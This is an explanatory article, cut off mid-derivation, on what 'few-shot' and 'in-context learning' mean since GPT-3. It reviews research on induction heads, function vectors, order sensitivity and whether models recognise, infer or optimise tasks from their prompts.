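# "Few-shot" and "in-context learning": what the GPT-3 terms mean and why they matter for AI safety

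## What "few-shot" and "in-context learning" mean

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from the text in its prompt, with no further training. The usual way to use it is few-shot prompting, in which a user writes a few worked examples into the prompt and then adds a new case for the model to answer. Both terms got their present meaning from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, the paper that introduced GPT-3. In-context learning matters for AI safety because text can change what a model does long after its developers have finished training and testing it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this ability makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate.

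### Basic concepts

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and calculates a loss for each token. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Fine-tuning is further training on data that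 developers choose for some purpose, and it changes the weights again.

A model's weights don't change when someone uses the finished model. Only the text in its context window changes, which is the text the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens; OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide gives sizes from the low hundreds of thousands to one million. GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers, in which components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. This is how an example at the top of a prompt can affect an answer at the bottom.

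### Few-shot learning before GPT-3

The term "few-shot learning" predates GPT-3. In machine learning, it meant getting a system to handle a new task or category from a few labelled examples, or from a single one in "one-shot learning". A network trained from scratch on five pictures will mostly memorise them. Researchers got round this with meta-learning, which trains a system on a large collection of small tasks, each with its own few examples. An outer loop adjusts the weights across these tasks until the system can adapt quickly to a new one. The inner loop is the adaptation to each task.

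Brown and colleagues cite Hochreiter and colleagues (2001) and Vinyals and colleagues (2016) for this older usage and call their own related to it, since both involve a broad range of tasks followed by rapid adaptation to a new one. But in a language model's first training, the tasks come from the text itself rather than from someone who sets them. For example, a model that must predict the next token on a page listing English words beside their French equivalents gets practice in translation. Ordinary training on such pages is the outer loop. The inner loop runs when the finished model processes a prompt, and Brown and colleagues called it "in-context learning".

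### The definitions of 2020

The standard method at the time was to fine-tune a model separately for each task, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues compared this with three conditions that leave the model's weights unchanged. In the zero-shot condition, the model gets an instruction in plain language but no demonstrations. A demonstration, or "shot", is a worked example with its input and answer. The one-shot condition adds one demonstration, and the few-shot condition adds as many as fit in the prompt, which for GPT-3 usually meant 10 to 100. Most people who speak of a few-shot prompt today mean one with three or five examples.

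A short prompt of this kind, modelled on one in OpenAI's guide, looks like this:

```
Label each review Positive, Negative or Neutral.

Review: The sound is superb and they fit me perfectly.
Label: Positive

Review: Decent battery, but the padding feels flimsy.
Label: Neutral

Review: It broke in a week and nobody answered my emails.
Label: Negative

Review: I would buy this again tomorrow.
Label:
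```

The most likely next token is "Positive", so a model that only continues text will complete the task. The second demonstration also shows that a mixed verdict counts as Neutral, which the instruction doesn't specify. Brown and colleagues said the zero-shot condition is sometimes "unfairly hard" because instructions can leave gaps like this. For example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres might not know what to put in it.

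On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer without reference documents, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no demonstrations, 68.0 with one and 71.2 in the few-shot condition. The few-shot score beat the best fine-tuned systems of the time that worked under the same restriction. The demonstrations used other questions, so they probably helped by showing the model what an answer should look like rather than by supplying missing facts. Even with demonstrations, GPT-3 struggled on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading-comprehension sets. Across eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (roughly, weights), the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened with size, which Brown and colleagues took as a hint that larger models are better at using their context.

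Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that their terms, despite the word "learning", are neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch when it processes the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Researchers still disagree about this.

### Two measures under one name

Few-shot accuracy is one way to measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used another, which needs no tasks. A model predicts tokens late in a document better than tokens near its start, because by then it has more to go on, and the size of that improvement shows how much use it makes of context. They computed

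token-loss difference = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token),

averaged over many documents. Since loss is a negative logarithm, a difference of 0.4 would mean that the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position (as a geometric mean). The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually plain, the 500th lies near the end of the 512-token windows that the team used, and other choices left their conclusions unchanged.

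This measure has the advantage of not depending on anyone's choice of tasks, but Olsson and colleagues concede that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. A model may benefit a good deal from names and phrases that recur in a document and still fail to follow a demonstrated task. Comparisons between models also need care, because a stronger model can have low loss late in the context simply by predicting every token better. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which still uses a version of the measure, separates low late loss from improvement over the model's own early loss.

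Training a model to predict the next token should also make its predictions improve somewhat as the context grows. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) illustrates this with a network trained on sequences of coin flips, where each sequence comes from one of many coins with different biases. At the start of a new sequence, the network has no information about which coin is being flipped. Each flip narrows the possibilities, and the loss falls. If the experimenter then uses a fair coin, the loss rises at first, because a single head or tail counts as evidence for a biased one. The fall in loss on the original coins is in-context learning by the token-loss measure, even though the context contains no demonstrations.

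Later authors have broadened the term further. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) applies it to any use of earlier observations to support later predictions, provided that the ability came from training over many sequences. This includes simple memory, working out what a pronoun refers to, few-shot learning and more complex adaptation. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to any model that adapts to a given context, whether or not it is a transformer. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses the narrow sense, learning a task from a few demonstrations. Most safety work needs an intermediate definition, in which a model adapts to a task using whatever text is in its context window, with its weights unchanged. That text can include instructions and the record of the model's own earlier actions as well as demonstrations, so a result about labelled examples does not automatically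 apply to every case.

### What demonstrations are for now

A base model like GPT-3 needed demonstrations because it had no training in following instructions. Developers now fine-tune their models to follow instructions, and reasoning models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. The companies that sell these models disagree somewhat about how useful demonstrations still are. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and adds that worked examples also shape the model's reasoning. It no longer says, as an earlier Anthropic guide did, that more examples mean better performance. Google's *Prompt design strategies* goes further and recommends always including demonstrations, though not so many that the model copies them too closely. Google's *Thinking prompting guide*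 credits them with improving the accuracy of its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying without examples first. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* consists of written instructions and doesn't mention demonstrations.

Experiments on reasoning tasks mostly favour OpenAI's default. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared prompts without examples to prompts with 1 to 16 worked solutions. People had written some of these solutions for the dataset, and the model itself generated the others, either freely or after the sentence "Let's think step by step". The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best result for each kind of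 example.

| Model | No examples | No examples, plus "Let's think step by step" | Human-written examples | Model's own solutions, produced freely | Model's own solutions, produced after "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

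Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, lost almost ten points with human-written examples and practically none with its own. Llama, a general-purpose model, gained from examples of every kind, but a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step did slightly better than human-written ones. Only solutions that Llama had itself produced after that instruction raised its score further. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that demonstrations distract a capable model by leading it to adopt someone else's style and layout. Part of what they measured is only layout. Qwen scored 3.0 percent with one human-written example when a simple program looked for the final answer in the dataset's own notation. It scored 86.9 percent in the same condition when the researchers prompted it to state its final number.

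However, style cannot be the whole explanation. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), long reasoning demonstrations lowered the scores of small and mid-sized reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, even though two of the models had trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, which also produced the demonstrations. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that strong models usually did no better with eight examples than with none, even when various methods were used to match the examples to the question. It concludes that the examples mainly affected the format of the output. The full-size DeepSeek-R1-0528 also scored lower with examples in *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about everyday situations under odd rules. It had a perfect score without examples and between 88 and 98 percent with them, depending on the rules. All of these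 models are much less capable than the current frontier models. For Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, the developers' advice is probably the better guide.

Developers still use demonstrations to test base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised scores, by different amounts for different models. A few-shot score therefore depends on the particular examples as well as the model. On harder problems, the demonstrations limited how long the model reasoned, so the model's developers removed them, sampled many answers to each question and checked whether any was right.

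### Few-shot scores and sudden abilities

Much of the evidence that language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow consists of few-shot scores. Wei and colleagues made this claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they define a few-shot ability as emergent when models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. *Emergence* (2025) counts 137 emergent abilities in their list. The claim matters for safety because, if it is true, tests on a small model would give little warning of what a larger one can do.

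Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from under 1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent. Plotted against model size, this looks like an ability appearing suddenly, even though the model's predictions have improved steadily. With continuous measures such as loss, Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes, that some genuine jumps might exist. The jump in score still matters to anyone who needs all ten tokens right, and the smooth curve helps mainly by making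 that jump easier to forecast.

Lu and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection, to the few-shot format itself. A few-shot score mixes the ability to do a task with the ability to use demonstrations, and larger models are better at the latter. They attribute the supposed new abilities to "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge", as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes a similar argument, in which a predictable improvement at using examples combines with training to follow instructions. This explanation fits the widening gap that Brown and colleagues saw between zero-shot and few-shot scores. It also shifts the question to in-context learning, which can itself appear abruptly. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference, a continuous measure, rises within a narrow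 stretch early in training.

The dispute has since narrowed. Du and colleagues, whom *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also quotes, compared models by training loss rather than size. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss drops below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when continuous metrics are used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps. They point to sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the models' internal representations. Much of this evidence comes from following single models through training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. It therefore shows that abrupt change happens but does not confirm the original list of 137.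 Barez and colleagues still consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

A sudden jump in ability can be predictable. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a task they could not yet do. Fine-tuning makes the jump appear in weaker models, and how much weaker depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Snell and colleagues fitted that relation using only small models, and could then predict whether an ability would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

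## How a model picks up a task from its prompt

Researchers have traced much of few-shot behaviour to particular attention heads. Nearly all of this work uses open models far smaller than frontier models, because it requires reading and changing a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token.

An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key computed at every token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average another set of numbers, called values, across those positions, and adds the result to the current token's activations. Layers run in order, so a head in a later layer can use what a head in an earlier layer added.

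### Induction heads

Suppose a story introduces someone called "Zorvane Plick", and a page later the text reaches "Zorvane" again. The name is invented, so the model cannot know the surname from training. If each half of the name is one token, two heads can supply it together:

1. At the first "Plick", a head in an early layer copies in the identity of the previous token. The activations there now record that "Zorvane" came just before.
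2. At the second "Zorvane", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches any token with "Zorvane" as its predecessor. It finds the first "Plick".
3. The later head copies the identity of "Plick" forward, which makes "Plick" more probable as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. It needs the earlier head's output, so a model with only one layer cannot have one.

Few-shot prompts rarely contain the new case word for word, so Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in larger models also match similar tokens, such as a word and its translation. They also proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they switched off a head to see what it contributed. Induction heads formed roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, as the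 token-loss difference rose to its final level. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the rise shifted with them.

The team rated its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. For small models built only from attention layers, it rated the causal evidence strong. Most transformers also have MLPs, layers that process each token's activations separately, and for small models of that type it rated the causal evidence medium. For large models the evidence was medium and correlational, so something else that develops during the same period of training could be responsible.

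### Function vectors

In 2023, Hendel et al. and Todd et al. independently found that a model condenses the task shown in a prompt's examples into a vector that works in other prompts. Hendel et al. gave a model a few-shot prompt and recorded the activations in one middle layer at the last token before the answer. They then gave the model a new case without examples and replaced the activations at the same place with the recorded ones. The model performed the task, such as naming a word's opposite, as if it had seen the examples.

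Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from individual heads, by a procedure that Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reuse. The experimenter first averages a head's output over many prompts for one task. The next step is to shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and to run the model with the head's output fixed at that average. The head's score is

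P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head fixed at its average) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt).

A high score means the head carries information about the task. The function vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' average outputs. When Yin and Steinhardt added it to the activations a third of the way through the network, most of their models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost from shuffling.

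A single vector does not capture every task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applied Hendel and colleagues' method to Gemma models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more demonstrations worked better. On the other two, which involved counting colours or fruits in a short list, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy even after 32 demonstrations. The vectors also worked only when taken from certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer, although a simple classifier could identify the task from almost any token.

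### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the twelve models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, no head ranked in the top 2 percent for both induction score and function-vector score. But the two scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than about 90 percent of the heads in its model, so removing the top induction heads also removes some that carry function vectors.

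To separate the two, they removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models above a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. This gap grew with model size. Induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank with size, and neither kind mattered much for it in the smallest models.

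This resolves much of the conflict with the earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference and did not separate the two kinds of head, and their best causal evidence came from small models. Their finding holds for that difference but does not extend to few-shot accuracy in larger models.

Induction heads may still be needed for function-vector heads to develop. In the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler induction mechanism helps models develop function-vector heads, though they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

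Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, strengthened induction heads by mixing short copied sequences into the training text of some of their models, which had 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This did not reliably improve few-shot scores. Removing the top induction heads still hurt performance more than removing random ones, especially in models trained only on natural text. These models are small, and some of the removed heads may also have carried function vectors, so the result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's.

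### A circuit for labelling sentences

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the most complete account so far of how such parts fit together. They gave base models prompts of this kind, usually with four to twelve demonstrations:

```
The train was late and the heating had failed -> bar
We laughed until the candles burned out -> foo
Nobody at the desk would help us -> bar
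The children loved every minute -> foo
They lost my booking twice ->
```

The right answer is "bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to get their meaning from the prompt. Gao and Gao score each prompt by its margin, ln P(right label) − ln P(other label), measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds in favor of the right label by about 2.7.

The activations at each label token work as a memory slot, with the class of the preceding sentence (here pleasant or unpleasant) as the key and the label as the value. Gao and Gao showed this by transplanting activations between prompts that differed in one respect. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt for Qwen3-4B, the values at the label tokens in nine of the model's 36 layers accounted for 86 percent of the effect on the answer. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the margin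 fell by 2.87 nats, and the keys in those layers accounted for 2.35 of that. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed almost nothing.

About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers put the class of each sentence into its slot. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare that class with the keys and collect the labels from the slots that match. A reader is in effect an induction head that matches the class of a sentence instead of a particular token. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads using exact repeats of random tokens, and a head that matches meanings might not score well on that test. This may be why they saw so little effect from removing induction heads.

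No single reader head is essential. Removing the most important one worsened the model's predictions by 0.09 nats, and removing twenty together worsened them by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads did not worsen them. Each head can add only a little to the final answer, so the model needs many of them.

A gate controls whether the readers retrieve anything. Attention weights must add up to one, so when a reader has nothing to retrieve, its attention goes to the first token of the prompt. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If one has, a signal at the final arrow makes the readers attend less to the first token and more to the slots. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20 percent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch, and these developed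 a gate only when the training data made retrieval unreliable until a label repeated.

Finally, about two dozen "brake" heads push against the label that appeared most recently. Removing them nearly tripled the average margin but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

The account covers only two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Gao and Gao found the same main parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads identified in one base model still performed the same function after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Some links in the account are weaker in some models than in others. When no label repeated, Llama-3.2-3B still produced a label 67 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for Qwen3-4B. A formula for the readers' attention, fitted on twelve demonstrations,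 failed on eighteen, so the account may not extend to many-shot prompts.

The circuit also depends on what the model already represents. These models did not learn to sort words by their third letter, however many demonstrations they were given, and Gao and Gao could not find this feature in the activations at the final arrow. For similar failed tasks, manually writing the missing class into the activations raised accuracy from 50 to 71 percent.

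### Sensitivity to order, balance and format

The same circuit helps explain why few-shot results depend on details that should be irrelevant. The readers favour later slots, and the brakes offset this only on average. Reordering the demonstrations left Qwen3-4B's mean margin unchanged, but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. The balance of labels also matters, because the last MLPs pull the answer towards the most common label.

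Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Order Matters* that Zhao and colleagues (2021) changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points only by reordering the examples in its prompt. Lu and colleagues (2021) found that some orders came close to the best results of the time, while others left the model near chance.

The order of demonstrations matters less in newer models, but it still affects accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the set changed. Accuracy tended to vary less with order in larger models, but GPT-5 Nano, at 2.3 points, varied more than most of the open models. Testing 64 to 128 orders on a separate set of questions usually found one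 close to the best, but a good order for one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another.

Adding demonstrations doesn't always make their order matter less. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, a 2026 study, the spread in results across five random orders shrank on classification tasks as demonstrations were added, but grew on reasoning tasks with worked solutions. Since the models had 14 billion parameters, neither this result nor the previous one shows how much order matters for the largest models now in use.

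Sclar and colleagues (2023) are usually cited for showing that models are sensitive to a prompt's format, meaning its separators, spacing and layout. The findings of Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest one reason. If the usable task vector forms at the colon before the answer, changing that colon or similar tokens could disturb the computation even with the same examples. Some apparent sensitivity comes only from how the answers are scored, as with Qwen in the Pushkin experiments.

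### When the ability appears in training, and when it fades

Whether a transformer learns in context depends on its training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels in its weights or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. The team tested for the second ability using new characters with arbitrary labels.

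In-context learning appeared when the data were bursty, so that a character tended to occur several times in one sequence, and when there were many rare characters. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 strengthened in-context learning. Networks that learned in context did not also memorise when all characters were equally common, but they did both when a character's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequency is in many languages. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not learn in context from the same data.

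The ability can also disappear. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued such training for up to a hundred times as long. In-context learning peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, even though every sequence contained the information needed to answer. Using deeper networks did not prevent the fading. Increasing the number of classes delayed it, and penalizing large weights seemed to stop it.

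A later study by some of the same researchers, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), identified the strategy that replaces in-context learning in a two-layer network. The network comes to choose, from the labels in the context, the one it memorized for that character during training. Its second-layer induction heads stay almost unchanged, while its first-layer heads stop copying the previous token. The two strategies therefore share parts, and the slow growth of the later one helps the earlier one form. In-context learning lasted when the matching example in the context was identical to the image to be labelled.

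*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that in-context learning also fades in networks that never form induction heads, so the pattern does not depend on them. It attributes the fading to a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) predicts that in-context learning will fade wherever using memorised knowledge ends up more accurate than using the context. In its experiments, in-context learning persisted when all of the context was relevant, and weakened but did not disappear when only half was.

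In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) measured how the variety of training data affects in-context learning. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from *K* random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. With fewer than about 94 processes, the network memorised them. With more, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new processes. Up to an estimated 7,000 processes, it would eventually go back to memorising, but beyond that it lacked the capacity. The lower threshold depends on how quickly the two mechanisms develop relative to each other, and it roughly doubled when the team slowed the growth of the induction circuit. Ordinary text is far more varied than these data, which may be why fading is easier to find in toy settings, but this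 experiment doesn't establish a threshold for language models.

In the seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy kept rising until training ended. More demanding uses of context can appear very late in training. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The examples include a single big thing but never several big things, which the model must then name. Following the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B preferred the copied answer and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

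Yang and colleagues traced the change across checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B by blocking the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, to see which part controlled the answer. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested meaning became more influential than the closest example. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the correct form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change for nearly a trillion tokens. In a smaller model, training on documents that defined endings and then tested them made the ability appear earlier, but suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying did not.

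## Whether the model learns, infers or optimises

The lookup circuit and function vectors show where a model stores a demonstrated task, but not what process puts it there, and Brown and colleagues left that question open. The model may only use the demonstrations to identify which familiar task the user wants (recognition). It may weigh many possible tasks by how probable the prompt makes each one (inference). Or it may fit a small model of its own to the demonstrations, as a training algorithm would (optimisation). The answer matters for safety because, if models optimise, training may have produced an optimiser with an objective that nobody chose. If they only recognise tasks, a prompt can bring out only what they already learned in training.

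### Recognition

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on prompts with 16 demonstrations whose labels were picked at random. On up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, and most models still did better than with no demonstrations. Scores fell more when the inputs came from unrelated text (3 to 16 points in most set-ups) or when random English words replaced the real labels (5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself). Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the possible answers, the kind of text and the layout, and that the model can already match inputs to answers.

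But a label such as "positive" reveals the task even without any examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports experiments that reversed the labels or replaced them with unrelated words. When every label in the prompt was reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. Since the scoring used the true labels, a score that far below chance means that the model mostly followed the prompt. The original GPT-3 models fell only to chance, so the two studies agree about GPT-3. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. After training to follow instructions, Google's PaLM models got better at using arbitrary labels but no longer followed reversed ones.

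The 2023 paper attributes both abilities to scale, and on one of its tasks only the 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance with arbitrary labels. Scale matters less now, at least for simple tasks. In Gao and Gao's experiments, even Qwen3-4B handled arbitrary labels well. It could not have learned in training that "foo" goes with pleasant sentences in that particular prompt, so the strict version of the recognition account is false. A weaker version still fits the evidence, since Gao and Gao's models attached new labels to distinctions they already represented and failed with one they seemed to lack.

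De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks in which prior knowledge of the data helps very little. The models had to say, for example, whether a binary string contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Average accuracy on most tasks peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than people usually put in a few-shot prompt, although de Wynter tried no more than 100 and two tasks peaked at 5 and 10. The best average was 94 percent for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 61 percent for reversal and 16 percent for working out the balance in a vending machine. Replacing the instructions with random words mattered less as the number of examples grew, which suggests that the models were getting the task from the examples.

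De Wynter uses a definition from learning theory under which a system has learned a task only if its error stays low when the test cases follow a different distribution from the examples. The models' accuracy fell as the two distributions moved apart, most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. This is a strict standard, though, and decision trees and the other conventional methods in the study also got worse on shifted cases in every task where de Wynter tried them, except the even-zeros task. These methods beat the language models' average on several tasks, but they had trained on 2,000 examples. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better.

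### Inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave recognition a precise, graded form. They suppose that every training document follows some hidden concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. When a prompt then lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the same computation leads to "Polish". The prediction is an average over possible tasks:

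P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all tasks.

A model's behaviour can change quickly even when every example carries the same weight of evidence. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the labels in a prompt are flipped. An example has a 90 percent chance of showing a flipped label if they are and a 10 percent chance if they aren't, so each flipped example multiplies the odds by nine. After two flipped examples the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45 percent. After three they are 729 to 99, or 88 percent. The third example therefore raises the model's probability of giving the next case a flipped label, averaged over both possibilities, from 46 to 80 percent.

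The same arithmetic fits the results on random labels. In a two-way task, about half of the random labels are right. Each right label divides the odds of flipping by nine and each wrong one multiplies them by nine, so they roughly cancel and flipping stays improbable, while the inputs and the layout still identify the task. But the account needs tests that hold for every prior, because a theorist who chooses the prior after seeing the result can explain almost anything. For example, one could say that instruction training gave PaLM stronger prior odds against flipped labels.

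Xie and colleagues proved, under strict assumptions, that the model's prediction becomes the best possible one with enough examples. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple processes that generate text by moving between hidden states), and the model must have learned that mixture exactly. Each example must also reveal more about the task than the prompt's odd format obscures, since a prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which ordinary text rarely does. The task must be one of the concepts behind the training text, so the theorem does not cover tasks that are new to the model. In experiments on synthetic text of this kind, small transformers learned in context, and so did recurrent networks, although these failed to on Chan and colleagues' data.

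When the order of the examples carries no information, Bayes' rule imposes two conditions on a model's predictions, whatever the prior. Reordering the examples must not change the prediction. The current prediction must also equal the average of the predictions the model would make after one more example, with each possible example weighted by the probability the model gives it. Falck and colleagues (2024) tested language models on data whose order carries no information and found violations of both conditions, according to *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026). The order effects that Li, Wang and colleagues measured also violate the first condition. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, find that language models "generally violate Bayes' rule" when they update beliefs in context.

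The account still has some support as an approximation. *Position* also cites Gupta and colleagues (2025), who came close to the ideal Bayesian prediction by averaging many sampled answers, even where a model's single answers were biased. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to stabilise a model's predictions until they are coherent in the Bayesian sense, which would be unnecessary if they were already coherent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds a Bayesian model of how large language models respond to demonstrations and to vectors added to their activations. The formula is probably a fair guide to how much evidence it takes to shift a model on average, but it doesn't reliably predict what one model will do with one prompt.

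### Optimisation

The usual algorithm for training a network is gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A transformer could do the same arithmetic on the examples in its prompt while its own weights stay fixed. Take examples (x_i, y_i) and a linear model that predicts w·x, with the loss

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)².

The gradient is Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 this equals −Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for a new input x_q is

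η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q).

A linear attention head can compute exactly this. It leaves out the step that makes attention weights add up to one, so its output is a sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. The x_i are the keys, the y_i are the values and x_q is the query, with η as a fixed factor.

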